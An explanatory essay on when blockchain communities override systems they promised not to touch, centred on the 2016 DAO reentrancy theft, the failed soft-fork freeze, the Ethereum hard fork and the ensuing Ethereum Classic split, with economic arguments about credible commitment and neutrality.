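# When communities override autonomous systems they had promised to leave alone

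## What was promised, and why promises not to interfere are hard to keep

Some software runs under rules that its makers promise never to make exceptions to. The best-known examples are blockchains, which are ledgers that many independent computers maintain together, and the programs that run on them. People trust such systems with money partly because no company, official or insider can later change the outcome. But if a thief finds a flaw, the software carries out the theft just as it would an honest payment, and the people who run it must either accept the loss or override it. An override is a deliberate act that stops, changes or reverses what an autonomous system did under its own rules. In the most famous case, in 2016, the community around the Ethereum blockchain undid a theft of about $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. Other blockchain communities have since faced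 the same choice, and designers of artificial intelligence face a version of it whenever they decide how far people will be able to stop or change a system after its release.

### How a blockchain works

A blockchain records transactions in batches called blocks. Each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry would break every link that follows. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, contrasts this with an ordinary database, where a simple command changes an entry.

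Many computers, called nodes, each hold a copy of the whole ledger, and no central office keeps a master copy. Each node checks every new block against the rules in its own software and rejects any block that breaks them. The operators who check and add blocks are called validators. In Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency to run on a blockchain, and in Ethereum's early years, they were miners, who raced to solve a computational puzzle for a prize of new coins. Anyone could mine without permission.

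A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds according to its code. It might hold a buyer's payment and release it to the seller on a fixed date, without a bank's approval. The program can't distinguish an intended withdrawal from an unintended one. If an error lets a caller withdraw the same deposit twice, both withdrawals are valid, and every node will record them. Using a flaw to take funds in a way the programmers never intended is called an exploit.

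A blockchain's rules exist only as software that people chose to install on their machines. Yaga and colleagues limit their guarantee that nobody can change a published transaction to "under normal operation". The guarantee no longer applies if enough operators install different software.

### The promise

Ethereum's founders wanted a blockchain that could run any smart contract, and they advertised its independence from the start. The Ethereum Foundation (2014), the non-profit behind the project, compared the planned network with the file-sharing system BitTorrent, saying that it would run on thousands of computers and that nothing "short of shutting down the Internet" would stop it. An early self-description, preserved on a web page titled *Ethereum*, said applications would run "exactly as programmed without any possibility of downtime, censorship, fraud or third party interference". The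 same text suggests uses such as a will or a futures contract, which carry out instructions that somebody gave long before. The promise had commercial value for such uses because a will is worth little if strangers can revise it after its maker dies. The DAO, itself a smart contract on Ethereum, repeated the theme and boasted of "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code", a line quoted by Gerard in *The DAO*.

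The slogan for this was "code is law". Myers, in *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*, traces it to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who drew on William Mitchell and Joel Reidenberg. Lessig was observing that the internet's software and hardware constrain what people can do there, much as laws constrain them elsewhere. Ethereum's early enthusiasts turned the observation into a norm, under which whatever a contract does is correct and authors who dislike the result should write better code next time.

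Myers points out that "code is law" is incomplete as a rule. A smart contract runs on top of the blockchain's own code, which people can also rewrite. If code is law at both levels, a patch that cancels a contract's result is as lawful as the result itself. People therefore have to decide which level prevails, and those who refuse the patch are also making that decision. A community may still be wise to treat its blockchain's rules as fixed, and Myers expects the case for doing so to grow stronger as systems mature and become harder to change.

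Ethereum's promise has become more modest. The Ethereum Foundation's *Mandate* of March 2026 rules out kill switches in the Foundation's own work and says the Foundation cannot force a hard fork on anyone. It also says that "no social layer should override protocol guarantees lightly", where the social layer means the people around the software. The word "lightly" implies that an override could sometimes be justified.

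### Four ways to override a blockchain

Engineers classify interventions as soft forks, hard forks, freezes and rollbacks. The two kinds of fork differ in how a rule change spreads among operators, while "freeze" and "rollback" describe what happens to the money, so one intervention can be both a soft fork and a freeze.

A soft fork tightens the rules. Validators who install it reject some blocks that older software would accept, but older software still accepts the blocks they make, so the change takes hold once a majority of validators adopt it. In June 2016, Ethereum's developers offered miners a soft fork to stop The DAO from paying out. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) set out the procedure. Miners voted in favour by starting their software with an extra instruction that slightly lowered the limit on computation in each block. If the limit, usually 4.7 million units, was 4 million or less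 at block 1,800,000, every miner with the updated software would start to block the payments, including those who had voted no. Miners who did nothing counted as voting against and risked producing blocks that the majority would reject.

A hard fork changes the rules in a way that older software rejects. Anyone who wants to keep dealing with the other users has to adopt the change, according to a NIST bulletin (2018). Before a later Ethereum upgrade, Jameson (2016) warned users in *FAQ* that old software would leave them "stuck on an incompatible chain". If enough people deliberately keep the old software, the blockchain splits into two, which share their history only up to the fork.

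A hard fork is not bound by the old rules, so it can do almost anything, including move money without the signature of the account that holds it. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) reported one such "irregular state change", in which the fork of July 2016 moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a contract from which The DAO's investors could reclaim it. Roughly 85% of miners followed, and the new software included a setting for users who refused the fork. Days earlier, Wilcke (2016) had written in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. Geth, one of the programs that ran Ethereum, still had to have a default for users who expressed no preference, and the developers let coin holders set it by vote.

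A freeze blocks particular accounts or assets from moving, without reassigning them. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes two ways to build one into a blockchain. Developers can embed the blocked addresses in the blockchain's own configuration, or the software can consult a list that operators change while it runs. The paper cites a scan of 166 blockchains that found working freeze functions in 16 and another 19 that could add them with minor changes. Some tokens also have a freeze function in their own contract, which the issuer can use with just its own key. People chose that software earlier, when they accepted a coin that had the function built in.

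A rollback discards recent blocks and restarts the chain from an earlier state. Validators must agree on which block to return to, load the same old copy of the chain and restart together. This erases honest transactions along with the theft, so a merchant who shipped goods against a payment in the discarded blocks loses that payment. Ethereum's fork of July 2016 moved particular balances without discarding any blocks or changing other people's transactions, though Myers notes that critics like to call it a rollback. A rollback does not need the community's consent. Attackers who controlled most of the computing power behind Ethereum Classic, the chain that continued without the 2016 fork, once rolled it back by more than a thousand blocks. Myers regards such an attack as just another choice of which chain to mine and with which software.

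### Binding oneself, and the temptation to get loose

If every override depends on what people agree to run, a promise not to interfere is a forecast of their future choices, and users have to decide whether to believe it. Economists call a promise credible when breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. The classic account of how to make a credible promise is Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which examines the advantage a negotiator gains from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

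Schelling's example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. Before talking to the seller, he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He shows the seller the bet. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller's best course is to accept $16,000. But Schelling saw that the seller could find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. One remedy is to bet with many people, because finding them all may cost the seller too much.

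A blockchain with thousands of independent validators works much like the promise made by Schelling's buyer. The buyer wanted to out-bargain a seller and the blockchain's makers want to reassure users, but both promises hold because the people who could cancel them are hard to assemble. The strength of a blockchain's promise therefore depends on who its validators are, since twenty companies that share a chat group can agree to cancel it in an afternoon.

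Schelling also describes publicly pledging one's reputation, a commitment that needs no third party. The pledge gives whoever makes it a familiar excuse for refusing someone a favour, which is that they would have to do the same for everyone. It works only if outsiders can see both the pledge and the outcome. Blockchains meet this condition unusually well because anyone can inspect the ledger.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a community can be tempted to break a promise that serves it, even when everyone agrees on the goal and nobody is short-sighted. Suppose society is best off if nobody builds houses on a certain flood plain, and the government announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the better policy, so they build, and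 army engineers then put up the dams. The government's plan is time-inconsistent, which means that it was the best policy to announce but is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

The formal version has two periods. Let S be society's welfare, π₂ the government's policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in the first and the second. People choose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and picks the best π₂ from there. The best plan made in advance also counts one further term:

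(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the brackets measures how much the expected policy changes people's earlier behaviour, and the part inside them measures what that change is worth. The two plans agree only if the product of these parts is zero. On a blockchain, x₁ would be how much money users put into the system and how carefully they check the code, and π₂ would be what the community does after a theft. By then users have already deposited their money, and the only visible question is whether to rescue it.

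Promises of this kind can be kept. Kydland and Prescott give patents as a second example. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but hardly anyone proposes cancelling patents for that reason, because people can see that it would discourage future inventions. Blockchain communities seem less settled. Elem and Talmon describe an "immutability–intervention paradox", in which users demand a rescue during a crisis but regard the power to rescue as a back door at other times.

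### A worked example

Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off. Users gain 100 from a system that nobody can override and 90 from one that insiders can. The difference of 10 is the trust lost because the power to override exists, whether or not anyone uses it. A harm occurs with probability p and reduces the gain by 60, or by 10 if insiders override the system. The binding promise is then worth 100 − 60p and the power to override is worth 90 − 10p, so the promise is better only when p is below 0.2. More generally, the threshold is the lost trust divided by the loss an override would prevent. If insiders were so trusted that the lost trust fell to 1, the promise would be better only for harms with less than a 2% chance.

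Once the harm occurs, an override saves 50, whatever p was. Users who foresee this will value the system at 90 from the start instead of 100, as if insiders already had the power to intervene. Because the developers promised never to intervene, they have built no tools for doing so. If they take so long to improvise an override that the whole loss occurs, the system is worth 90 − 60p, which is worse than either honest alternative.

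| Chance of harm | Binding promise | Declared power to override | Promise nobody believes, no tool ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | 89 | 84 |
| 20% | 88 | 88 | 78 |
| 30% | 82 | 87 | 72 |

An improvised rescue that works perfectly would raise the last column only to the level of the declared power. Reputation can do better, but a promise that rests on it holds best when thefts are small. If breaking the promise would lose the community 200 in future trust, it will not override to save 50. But if a theft ten times as large would cause a loss of 600, and an override would cut that to 100, the community would save 500 by overriding, so it breaks its promise.

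### Credible neutrality

The example is too crude because it treats every override as equally damaging to trust. *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (Buterin, 2020) offers a way to distinguish them. A mechanism is credibly neutral if anyone can see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against particular people. The rule "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" meets this standard, but giving 1,000 coins to a programmer named Bob does not, even if he deserves them. Buterin gives four rules for designing such mechanisms: write no specific people or outcomes into them, make the code and its execution publicly verifiable, keep them simple, and do not change them too often. It also matters that participants can see that others recognize the mechanism as fair, because everyone wants assurance that the others will not soon abandon it.

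By this standard most overrides look bad. The specification Wilcke published for the 2016 fork listed the addresses of The DAO and its offshoots, and named the contract that would receive their ether. It put specific parties and a specific outcome into the rules after everyone knew who would gain. A freeze list has the same defect, but a standing rule that delayed every large withdrawal by a week would not, because nobody could know in advance whom it would help.

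Buterin thinks a mechanism can be neutral and still terrible, as critics often argue patents are. He also accepts imperfectly neutral measures where no neutral one yet solves the problem, but he would limit how long they last and leave people free to exit if they come to distrust the result. A hard fork by its nature provides some of that freedom. The users who rejected the 2016 fork kept the old chain running, and *The Ethereum Classic Declaration Of Independence* claimed that this chain kept the original promise of freedom from "censorship, fraud or third party interference".

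## The DAO theft of 2016 and how Ethereum reversed it

The DAO, short for decentralized autonomous organization, was the fund at the centre of the 2016 fork. It began as a showcase for smart contracts and worked like a venture capital firm with no managers. People sent ether to a smart contract and received tokens, which let them vote on which projects to fund and on changes to the fund's code. Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote the software. A few volunteers called curators kept the list of addresses that could receive the fund's money.

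The sale ran from 30 April to 28 May 2016. DuPont (2017) reports that an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people contributed 11,994,260.98 ether. That was about 14% of all the ether then in existence. No earlier crowdfunding campaign had raised as much. Ether's price was changing quickly, so published dollar values range from about $150 million for the sale to more than $200 million just before the theft.

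The terms on the website that promoted The DAO, reproduced in Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights*, gave the code priority over everything else. Any plain-English description was "merely offered for educational purposes", and wherever a description and the program disagreed, "The DAO's code controls". The terms also warned that a bug could cost holders all their ether. In a note published with the code, Slock.it added that the word "contract" was a programming convention and did not imply a legal agreement. Few buyers probably checked what they were accepting. *The Limits of Code Deference* (Hinkes, 2021) points out that people used The DAO through software that hid the code, and nobody had to read it before paying in.

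These terms, taken literally, made theft from The DAO impossible. The Cornell computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer wrote on the day of the attack, in *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (Hacking Distributed, 2016), that he was not sure it counted as a hack, because nobody had written down what the program was supposed to do and so there was nothing to compare its behaviour with.

### A withdrawal that could repeat itself

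Token holders who wanted to leave the fund could not withdraw their ether directly. They had to "split" from the fund by creating a copy of it, called a child DAO, and moving a proportional share of the ether there. This protected minorities by letting people who lost a vote leave before the fund spent their money on a project they disliked.

The function that carried out a split did three things in this order:

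1. It worked out the holder's share from their recorded token balance and sent that much ether to the child DAO.
2. It paid the holder any reward they had earned from the fund's investments.
3. It set the holder's token balance to zero.

The problem was in the second step. An Ethereum account can be a contract, and paying it makes its code run. That code can call other contracts, including the one that is in the middle of paying it. The attacker's account was a contract that responded to any payment by requesting the same split again. The first request had not yet reached the third step, so the token balance was still intact and The DAO sent the same share a second time. The fund had made no investments and owed no rewards, but the function made the payment even when the amount was zero, which triggered the attacker's code.

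Suppose, with invented figures, that the fund holds 1,000 ether and the attacker's tokens entitle them to 10.

| Event | Attacker's recorded share | Ether in the child DAO | Ether left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| First request sends the share | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Reward payment triggers a second request | 10 | 20 | 980 |
| Reward payment triggers a third request | 10 | 30 | 970 |
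| Attacker's code stops asking, and all three requests finish | 0 | 30 | 970 |

If the programmers had put the third step first, the second request would have found a share of zero and moved nothing.

The attack should have ended at the last row of the table, because by then the attacker has no tokens left to split. To get around this, the attacking contract transferred its tokens to a second account just before the nested requests finished. The requests then set an already empty balance to zero, and the second account could return the tokens to start the cycle again. Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, so one transaction could repeat the payout only about 30 times, but nothing limited the number of transactions.

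Gerard lists several warnings that preceded the theft. On 27 May, Sirer, Dino Mark and Vlad Zamfir called for a moratorium on The DAO. On 9 June, the programmer Peter Vessenes described this type of attack in general terms. On 12 June, Stephan Tual of Slock.it announced in the title of a post that no DAO funds were at risk. By then the attacker was probably already waiting. According to a Q&A in the AI Incident Database, the attacker needed seven days to initiate the split, which puts the first step no later than 10 June, and created the two contracts used in the theft two days beforehand. Slock.it's developers had drafted an update that repaired the reward function, but it would not have stopped this attack. The repaired function was safe by itself but still dangerous when the split function called it, and reviewers tended to check functions one at a time.

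On 17 June the attacker drained about 3.6 million ether in a few hours, close to a third of the fund and roughly 4% of all ether. Contemporary reports valued the loss at anything from $40 million to more than $60 million, the figure given in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016). Sirer's $40 million covered only about the first 2 million ether. WithSecure (2016) later put the full loss at about $53 million. Ether's price fell sharply during the attack, so the amount in ether is the more reliable measure.

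### Why the stolen ether could not leave

The attacker exploited the split function, which moved the ether into a child DAO, as every split did. People soon nicknamed this child the Dark DAO. It ran the same code as its parent, so nobody could withdraw anything during its 27-day creation period. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, told users about this delay within hours of the attack, and Ethereum's developers later gave 14 July as the earliest date the funds could move.

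Even then, the attacker could not have sent the ether straight to an exchange. Leaving the child DAO required another split, into a grandchild, and according to Sirer, converting a child's contents into ordinary ether would take another 34 days. That matches a week's notice for the new split plus a second 27-day creation period. The attacker therefore could not have spent any of the ether before mid-August.

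The rescuers had less time than that, because any rescue had to name the contracts that held the money, and a grandchild would be a new contract at a new address. A split proposed on 14 July could go through on 21 July, the deadline that Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported for the hard fork. On the chain that continued without the fork, the attacker had emptied the Dark DAO by 25 July, according to a forum comment that Gerard cites.

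Peter Van Valkenburgh of the research group Coin Center told Bitcoin Magazine that the delay was one of the affair's bright spots, because it gave users, miners and developers time to decide what to do. It helped the rescuers largely by luck. It also trapped honest holders, who, like the attacker, could not withdraw directly. They could move their funds into a child DAO, but it would have the same flaw, and Sirer warned that the attacker could follow them and drain the child DAO before its owner could upgrade it.

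A court could not easily have used the time either. Hinkes notes that The DAO had no officers or registered agent and never verified who its members were. A judge can freeze assets only by ordering someone to do it, and no single person could stop the contract. The only people who could still act were those who ran Ethereum itself and anyone willing to use the attacker's own method.

### Draining the rest first

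The waiting period applied only to ether that had already left the fund. About 8 million ether remained in The DAO, and after 17 June anyone could copy the attack. Volunteers known as the Robin Hood group therefore exploited the flaw to move the remaining ether into child DAOs, intending to hold it for its owners. They were white hats, hackers who break into a system to protect it.

The counter-drain protected the money from copycats only temporarily, because the white hats' child DAOs ran the same faulty code and other token holders could join a split. On 22 June CoinDesk (2016) reported that the attacker had obtained a small stake in two of the child DAOs. Lefteris Karapetsas, a Slock.it developer, explained that somebody had put ether into The DAO solely to join one of the white hats' splits. Once that split's creation period ended in late July, the attacker could run the exploit there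 too. The white hats could use the same method against the attacker, and the two sides might have kept draining each other's contracts through successive generations of child DAOs. Karapetsas treated the delay as time for the community to prepare a fork.

Hacking Distributed (2016) estimated that without a fork, investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money, depending on how the contest between the attacker and the white hats went. A successful freeze would have limited the loss to 30%, because the stolen ether would have stayed locked permanently and the white hats could have returned 0.70 ether for each ether invested. Recovering the other 30% required taking the attacker's balance away.

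### The freeze that failed

Buterin proposed the freeze on the day of the attack. From a set block onwards, miners would refuse any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or of any contract with identical code. He wrote in capitals that there would be no rollback. A week later, Szilágyi released a version that miners could vote on through the limit on computation. It let a few approved accounts withdraw the money and return it to its owners. It also froze every child DAO, including those of investors who had split off legitimately. The developers promised a later patch to exempt them.

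They expected the vote to close on 30 June. On 28 June Hacking Distributed published a flaw in the freeze itself.

The flaw came from the way Ethereum charges for computation. The sender of a transaction pays a fee, measured in units called gas, for each step that miners carry out, even if the transaction fails. This makes it expensive to swamp the network with useless work. Under the freeze, however, a miner who found that a transaction touched The DAO had to leave it out of the block, and the sender then paid nothing. An attacker could send a program that calculated a million cryptographic hashes and tried to withdraw from The DAO in its last line. The miner would do all the work and collect no fee. The attacker could even offer an enormous fee, which nobody would ever collect, so that miners would process these transactions first.

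Miners could not screen out these transactions by reading them first, because a program can disguise the address it will call, and in general the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it. Charging for the blocked transactions would have solved the problem, but the existing rules had no category for a transaction that failed because it touched The DAO. Older software would have rejected any block that contained one, so this fix required a hard fork. Hacking Distributed argued that a lower limit on computation, or a ban on accounts that sent such transactions, would only weaken an attack. No one would have lost coins, but most blocks might have been empty for as long as the attack lasted.

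Ethereum's developers agreed the same day. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, rated both the likelihood and the severity of the problem as high and advised miners to return to the previous version or run the new one without the voting option. He added that the matter was not urgent, because the stolen ether could not move before 14 July. The freeze never took effect. The developers had given miners six days to install a change to the rules of a live financial network, and outsiders found the flaw with two days left. If The DAO had allowed direct withdrawals, the rescue would have failed at this point.

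### What the hard fork changed

The remaining options were to carry out a hard fork or accept the loss. A bitter argument followed over whether Ethereum should rescue one fund's investors, but the change itself was small, adding a single exceptional instruction. *EIP-779*, the official record of the fork, notes that, unlike other hard forks, this one changed none of Ethereum's rules for running programs, formatting transactions or building blocks (Detrio, 2017).

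Under the procedure Wilcke had published on 15 July, the developers finalized the list of affected accounts at block 1,880,000. At the start of block 1,920,000, the new software moved all the ether in those accounts to the refund contract. It also required a marker in that block and the nine after it, which helped software tell the two chains apart. The Chinese mining company BW.com produced block 1,920,000 on 20 July, 33 days after the theft and a day before the deadline.

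The fork moved 12 million ether, far more than the attacker had taken. Most of it came from the white hats. The fork took over their holdings as well as the attacker's so that every investor could exchange DAO tokens for ether in the same place and at the same rate, 1 ether for 100 tokens.

The refund contract had a second function, through which The DAO's curators could withdraw any surplus. Let E be the ether in the refund contract, T the value of all DAO tokens at the refund rate, and R the value of the tokens that holders have already handed in. Outstanding claims are then T − R, and the curators could take only

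E − (T − R)

At the fork, the refund contract held about 12 million ether and token holders could claim about 11.5 million, leaving a surplus of about half a million. If holders then reclaimed 4.5 million, the contract's balance and the remaining claims would fall by the same amount, and the surplus would not change. The curators could therefore never withdraw ether that a token holder might still claim. They needed the surplus because people who bought late in the sale had paid more than 1 ether per 100 tokens, and because the attack had left some balances that no simple formula could settle.

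Ethereum reversed the theft in roughly the way a bank adds a correcting entry to its books. This was not a rollback, though it is often called one, because the transactions of 17 June are still in the ledger for anyone to inspect, along with every payment that uninvolved people made in the following month.

Hinkes makes a related mistake when he writes that the fork eliminated The DAO's code from the blockchain. The refund contract called The DAO to look up how many tokens each person held and to collect them, so it could not have paid anyone if The DAO's code had disappeared.

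### Who chose the fork

The poll of coin holders that set Geth's default ran on a website called Carbonvote. Holders voted by sending an empty transaction to one of two addresses, and the site weighted each vote by the ether in the sender's account. Wilcke announced that the developers would read the result at block 1,894,000. Ethereum was adding about 6,000 blocks a day that summer, so that block came roughly a day after his post.

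Holders of about 87% of the ether in the poll favoured the fork. Futurism reported this as 87% of ether holders, which badly overstates the support. Only about 4.5 million ether took part, around 5.5% of the supply. The votes in favour came to about 4 million ether, less than 5% of the supply and only slightly more than the attacker had stolen. The other holders did not necessarily object, and many probably never heard about the poll in time, but the poll was too small to establish what Ethereum's users as a whole wanted. It did give the developers a reason, other than their own opinion, to choose one default over the other.

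Miners did not vote on the hard fork as they had on the freeze. The change had no threshold to meet and took effect at block 1,920,000 on every machine set to accept it. Miners showed their choice by which chain they extended. The new chain's share of roughly 85% is stronger evidence of consent than the poll, since miners had to install new software to follow the fork. It is still an imperfect measure, because the new software joined the fork by default unless the miner added an instruction when starting it.

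Refunds began at once, and token holders had reclaimed about 4.5 million ether by the time Buterin announced the fork's success on 20 July. The curators controlled about 463,000 more for the irregular cases. Most investors got their money back, and Hinkes knows of no lawsuit filed or decided over the theft.

Six days later the Ethereum Foundation committed its resources to the forked chain. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, justified this by citing the poll and the number of applications and services that had adopted the new chain. Everyone who had owned ether before block 1,920,000 now owned the same amount on both chains. The fork had not changed the transaction format, so a payment signed for one chain was also valid on the other, and a stranger could copy it across and move coins the owner had meant to keep. Buterin advised people who wanted to use their coins on the old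 chain to separate the two holdings first, using a contract written for the purpose, and to test it with a very small amount before moving the rest.

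## The argument over the DAO fork and what followed

Many people who had never put money into The DAO thought the fork had broken Ethereum's promise to them. Some of those who stayed with the old chain, Ethereum Classic, still argue that it did. Burns (2025), in *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, describes "code is law" as "a moral commitment to the permanence of truth".

### The case for reversing the theft

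Opponents called the fork a bailout, comparing it to the bank rescues of 2008. *An Ethereum hard fork is not a bailout*, a blog post from Colony, a start-up building on Ethereum, rejected the comparison, arguing that the banks had lost money through their own greed and taxpayers had covered the loss, whereas The DAO's investors were victims of a crime still in progress. The fork also took no ether from bystanders, since it moved only what The DAO and its offshoots held.

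Supporters thought code existed to serve people, who should correct it when it failed them. In CoinDesk's *DAO Critic Defends Ethereum Hard Fork as 'Rite of Passage'* (2016), Sirer mocked the belief that a blockchain's length gives it value, calling it "long-chain fetishism". He said dollars and cryptocurrencies are both valuable because a community believes in them. On this view, the community is the source of the currency's value, so it does not damage that source by repairing an outcome that almost nobody wanted.

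The thief's large share of all ether added urgency. In *Will ETH Survive?*, an excerpt from her history of the period, Shin writes that this share gave the thief significant control over the young network. According to her record of a group chat on the day of the theft, Dino Mark, who had co-signed the call for a moratorium, told exchange operators that the price would fall to $0.50 if the thief sold millions of ether.

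Ethereum was only a year old, and Colony's post said its application programmers were "working by candlelight". In IBTimes' *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*, published before the fork, Sirer said undoing a mistake so early "would set no precedent". Buterin argued in the same article that hard forks were more democratic than soft forks, which a few large miners could impose on everyone else. He was glad that the flaw in the freeze had made soft forks harder. In AVC's *Hard Forks*, the investor Fred Wilson thought hard forks should be rare but called this one an important milestone.

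Sirer had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis. On the day of the theft he wrote on Hacking Distributed that reversing it would "send a terrible message", and asked how smart contracts would then be better than paper ones, a question the fork's opponents kept asking.

### The case for keeping the promise

Three days after the theft, Yago (2016) argued in *Why the Wrong Response to The DAO Attack Could Kill Ethereum* that ether was valuable only because smart contracts ran by rules that everyone knew in advance. Yago, who ran a company that helped financial institutions use blockchains, wrote that if people had to interpret what a contract was meant to do, then the community, courts or governments could reverse it. In that case, he could not see why ether should have any value. Bitcoin's developers had forked when their own software broke, but never because people disliked the result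 of software that worked. A miners' vote did not reassure him either. Miners were supposed to apply the rules mechanically, and if they had to use judgement, "we are at the mercy of their good sense".

An essay published by the P2P Foundation argued that miners had the power to reverse the theft but not the right, because the most basic principle of law is that people must keep their agreements. It rejected any fork, soft or hard, that "makes an exception for a specific address". Buterin's essay on credible neutrality set out nearly the same criterion four years later.

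Other opponents worried that the fork would invite further demands for intervention. In *A Crypto-Decentralist Manifesto*, Arvicco (2016) argued that nobody wastes effort trying to change a ledger that can't be changed, but that once there is a loophole, determined interest groups will exploit it at everyone else's expense. BitMEX's *Vitalik* raised the question of what principle would justify refusing a fork if a Ponzi scheme had collected a tenth of all bitcoins and its victims were begging miners for one. In the chat that Shin records, Philip Potter of the exchange Bitfinex warned of far-reaching consequences if any government realized that it could press a supposedly leaderless system into a rollback.

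Opponents also suspected favouritism. *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (DuPont, 2017) notes that Buterin was one of The DAO's twelve curators. Critics also said that Ethereum's core developers had invested heavily in the fund. Colony's *Why a post hard fork Ethereum will be more valuable*, another post in favour of the fork, opens with a disclosure that its writer held DAO tokens. The refund gave developers and strangers the same rate, so any favouritism lay in choosing this loss for rescue. Colony's first post conceded that no objective test could say when a fork was justified and compared the problem to defining pornography: "we'll know it when we see it". This is the weakest point in the case for the fork, because without a rule every victim has a reason to lobby, and those who know the developers will usually lobby most effectively.

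### Who had consented

The DAO's terms contradicted supporters of the fork who said that users never agreed to theft, though few buyers had probably checked what those terms meant. The fork was harder to justify to the owners of the roughly 86% of ether held outside The DAO, who had relied on Ethereum's promise not to intervene, regardless of the fund's terms.

The evidence that those owners agreed to an exception is weak, given the poll's low turnout and software that joined the fork by default. In its August 2016 declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic called the poll "unrepresentative" and complained that the developers had described it as unofficial, then gone back on this a day before deciding to fork. Some users were asked explicitly, since Buterin mentions a yes-or-no choice in Mist, a program for using Ethereum. If every program had required an answer before starting, the developers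 would have learned far more about what people wanted.

Sirer told IBTimes that developers were only reacting to "clear community sentiment". But according to DuPont, a member of the Ethereum Foundation summoned leading developers to an internal chat channel within hours of the attack, and the group pressed the major exchanges to stop trading ether. Some exchanges resisted, fearing panic and damage to their reputations, before they gave in. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) probably comes closest to the truth. It says that a small group with technical and economic influence coordinated an emergency intervention, and that miners, exchanges, developers and users then ratified it by adopting the new chain.

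Ratification gives a decision some legitimacy, especially where there was no procedure for agreeing in advance. But it doesn't show how many people approved. Alex Van de Sande, a designer at the Foundation who opposed the fork, told IBTimes that money is worth something because enough people believe that others will believe in it. So a miner who disliked the fork but expected everyone else to follow it had good reason to follow it too, because a miner who didn't risked earning coins that nobody would buy.

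### What the right to leave was worth

The best answer to these doubts is that nobody had to accept the result. Five days before the fork, Ethereum Classic (2016) announced a project to keep the original chain running for anyone who wanted to stay on it. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes such splits as voting with one's feet.

Dissenters could even take their wealth with them, since they owned coins on both chains. Hackett (2016), in *Can This 22-year-old Coder Out-Bitcoin Bitcoin?*, reported in September that ether was trading at about $12 and Classic's coin at about $1. A dissenter who owned 100 of each could sell the ether and buy roughly 1,200 more Classic coins. But Classic's coin had a price only because other people had chosen to trade and mine it. According to a history by Ethereum Classic (2025), many had dismissed the old chain as dead until the exchange Poloniex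 listed its coin, followed quickly by Kraken and Bitfinex.

Dissenters could not take the rest of the network with them. The Foundation put its resources into the forked chain, which also kept the name, a trademark the Foundation owned according to the Wikipedia article *Ethereum Classic*. *Earl of Etherereums Case* (2016) observed that every Ethereum user had to choose a side. For example, a contract that promised its holder a gold bar would now exist on both chains, but there would still be only one gold bar, so the issuer would have to say which contract counted.

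Much of the practical burden fell on people who had wanted no change. According to the declaration, exchanges and thousands of users lost coins because the developers had left out protection against copying payments from one chain to the other. Buterin suggested that Classic's community carry out its own hard fork to change the transaction format.

The freedom to leave does much to justify an override to holders who merely disagree with it, but it offers little to the person whose property the override takes. The attacker kept about 3.6 million coins on the old chain, worth about $3.6 million at Hackett's prices. The same number on the new chain would have been worth about $43 million. Few people mind when the loser is a thief, but Van de Sande was thinking of later cases and did not want to help build a world in which "a very wealthy minority, or a very angry majority" could take a group's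 property.

### Whether Classic kept the rules

In its declaration, the Ethereum Classic community said it had simply continued the original chain. But Myers argues that refusing a patch is also a human decision, and she therefore calls "code is law" a taboo at best.

Myers is right that code did not rule by itself on either chain, but that doesn't make the two communities' choices equivalent. Repaying a loan is also a choice, and it is still different from defaulting. Classic's supporters chose to keep the rules that everyone had signed up to. They can't claim that their chain is beyond human control, only that they declined to use that control. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* similarly concludes that immutability in general depends on the people who maintain a blockchain, so if two communities ran identical software with identical settings, one chain could still be harder to change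 than the other.

People who keep a promise by choice must also agree on what it covers. The declaration forbade any change to the ledger's history but allowed forks that upgraded the technology. Arvicco's manifesto, which Classic's website also carries, demanded 100% consensus for any change to the rules, so a single user could block a security fix. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) reports that somebody soon proposed a hard fork of Classic after technical problems came to light, and true believers threatened to respond with an "Ethereum Classic Classic". Five years later, *Arguing against the proposed protocol-layer treasury for Ethereum Classic* (2021) opened its objections to a plan for a treasury built into the protocol by quoting the manifesto.

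The worst damage to Classic's record came from repeated attacks by outsiders, including the thousand-block rollback. A chain with little computing power behind it is cheap to overpower, so the community could not stop attackers from reversing transactions, which it had promised never to do itself, even for a good reason. Classic's developers responded by hiring lawyers, which Myers points out is a bad fit for a community that treats code as the only law.

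### Emergency powers that nobody had written down

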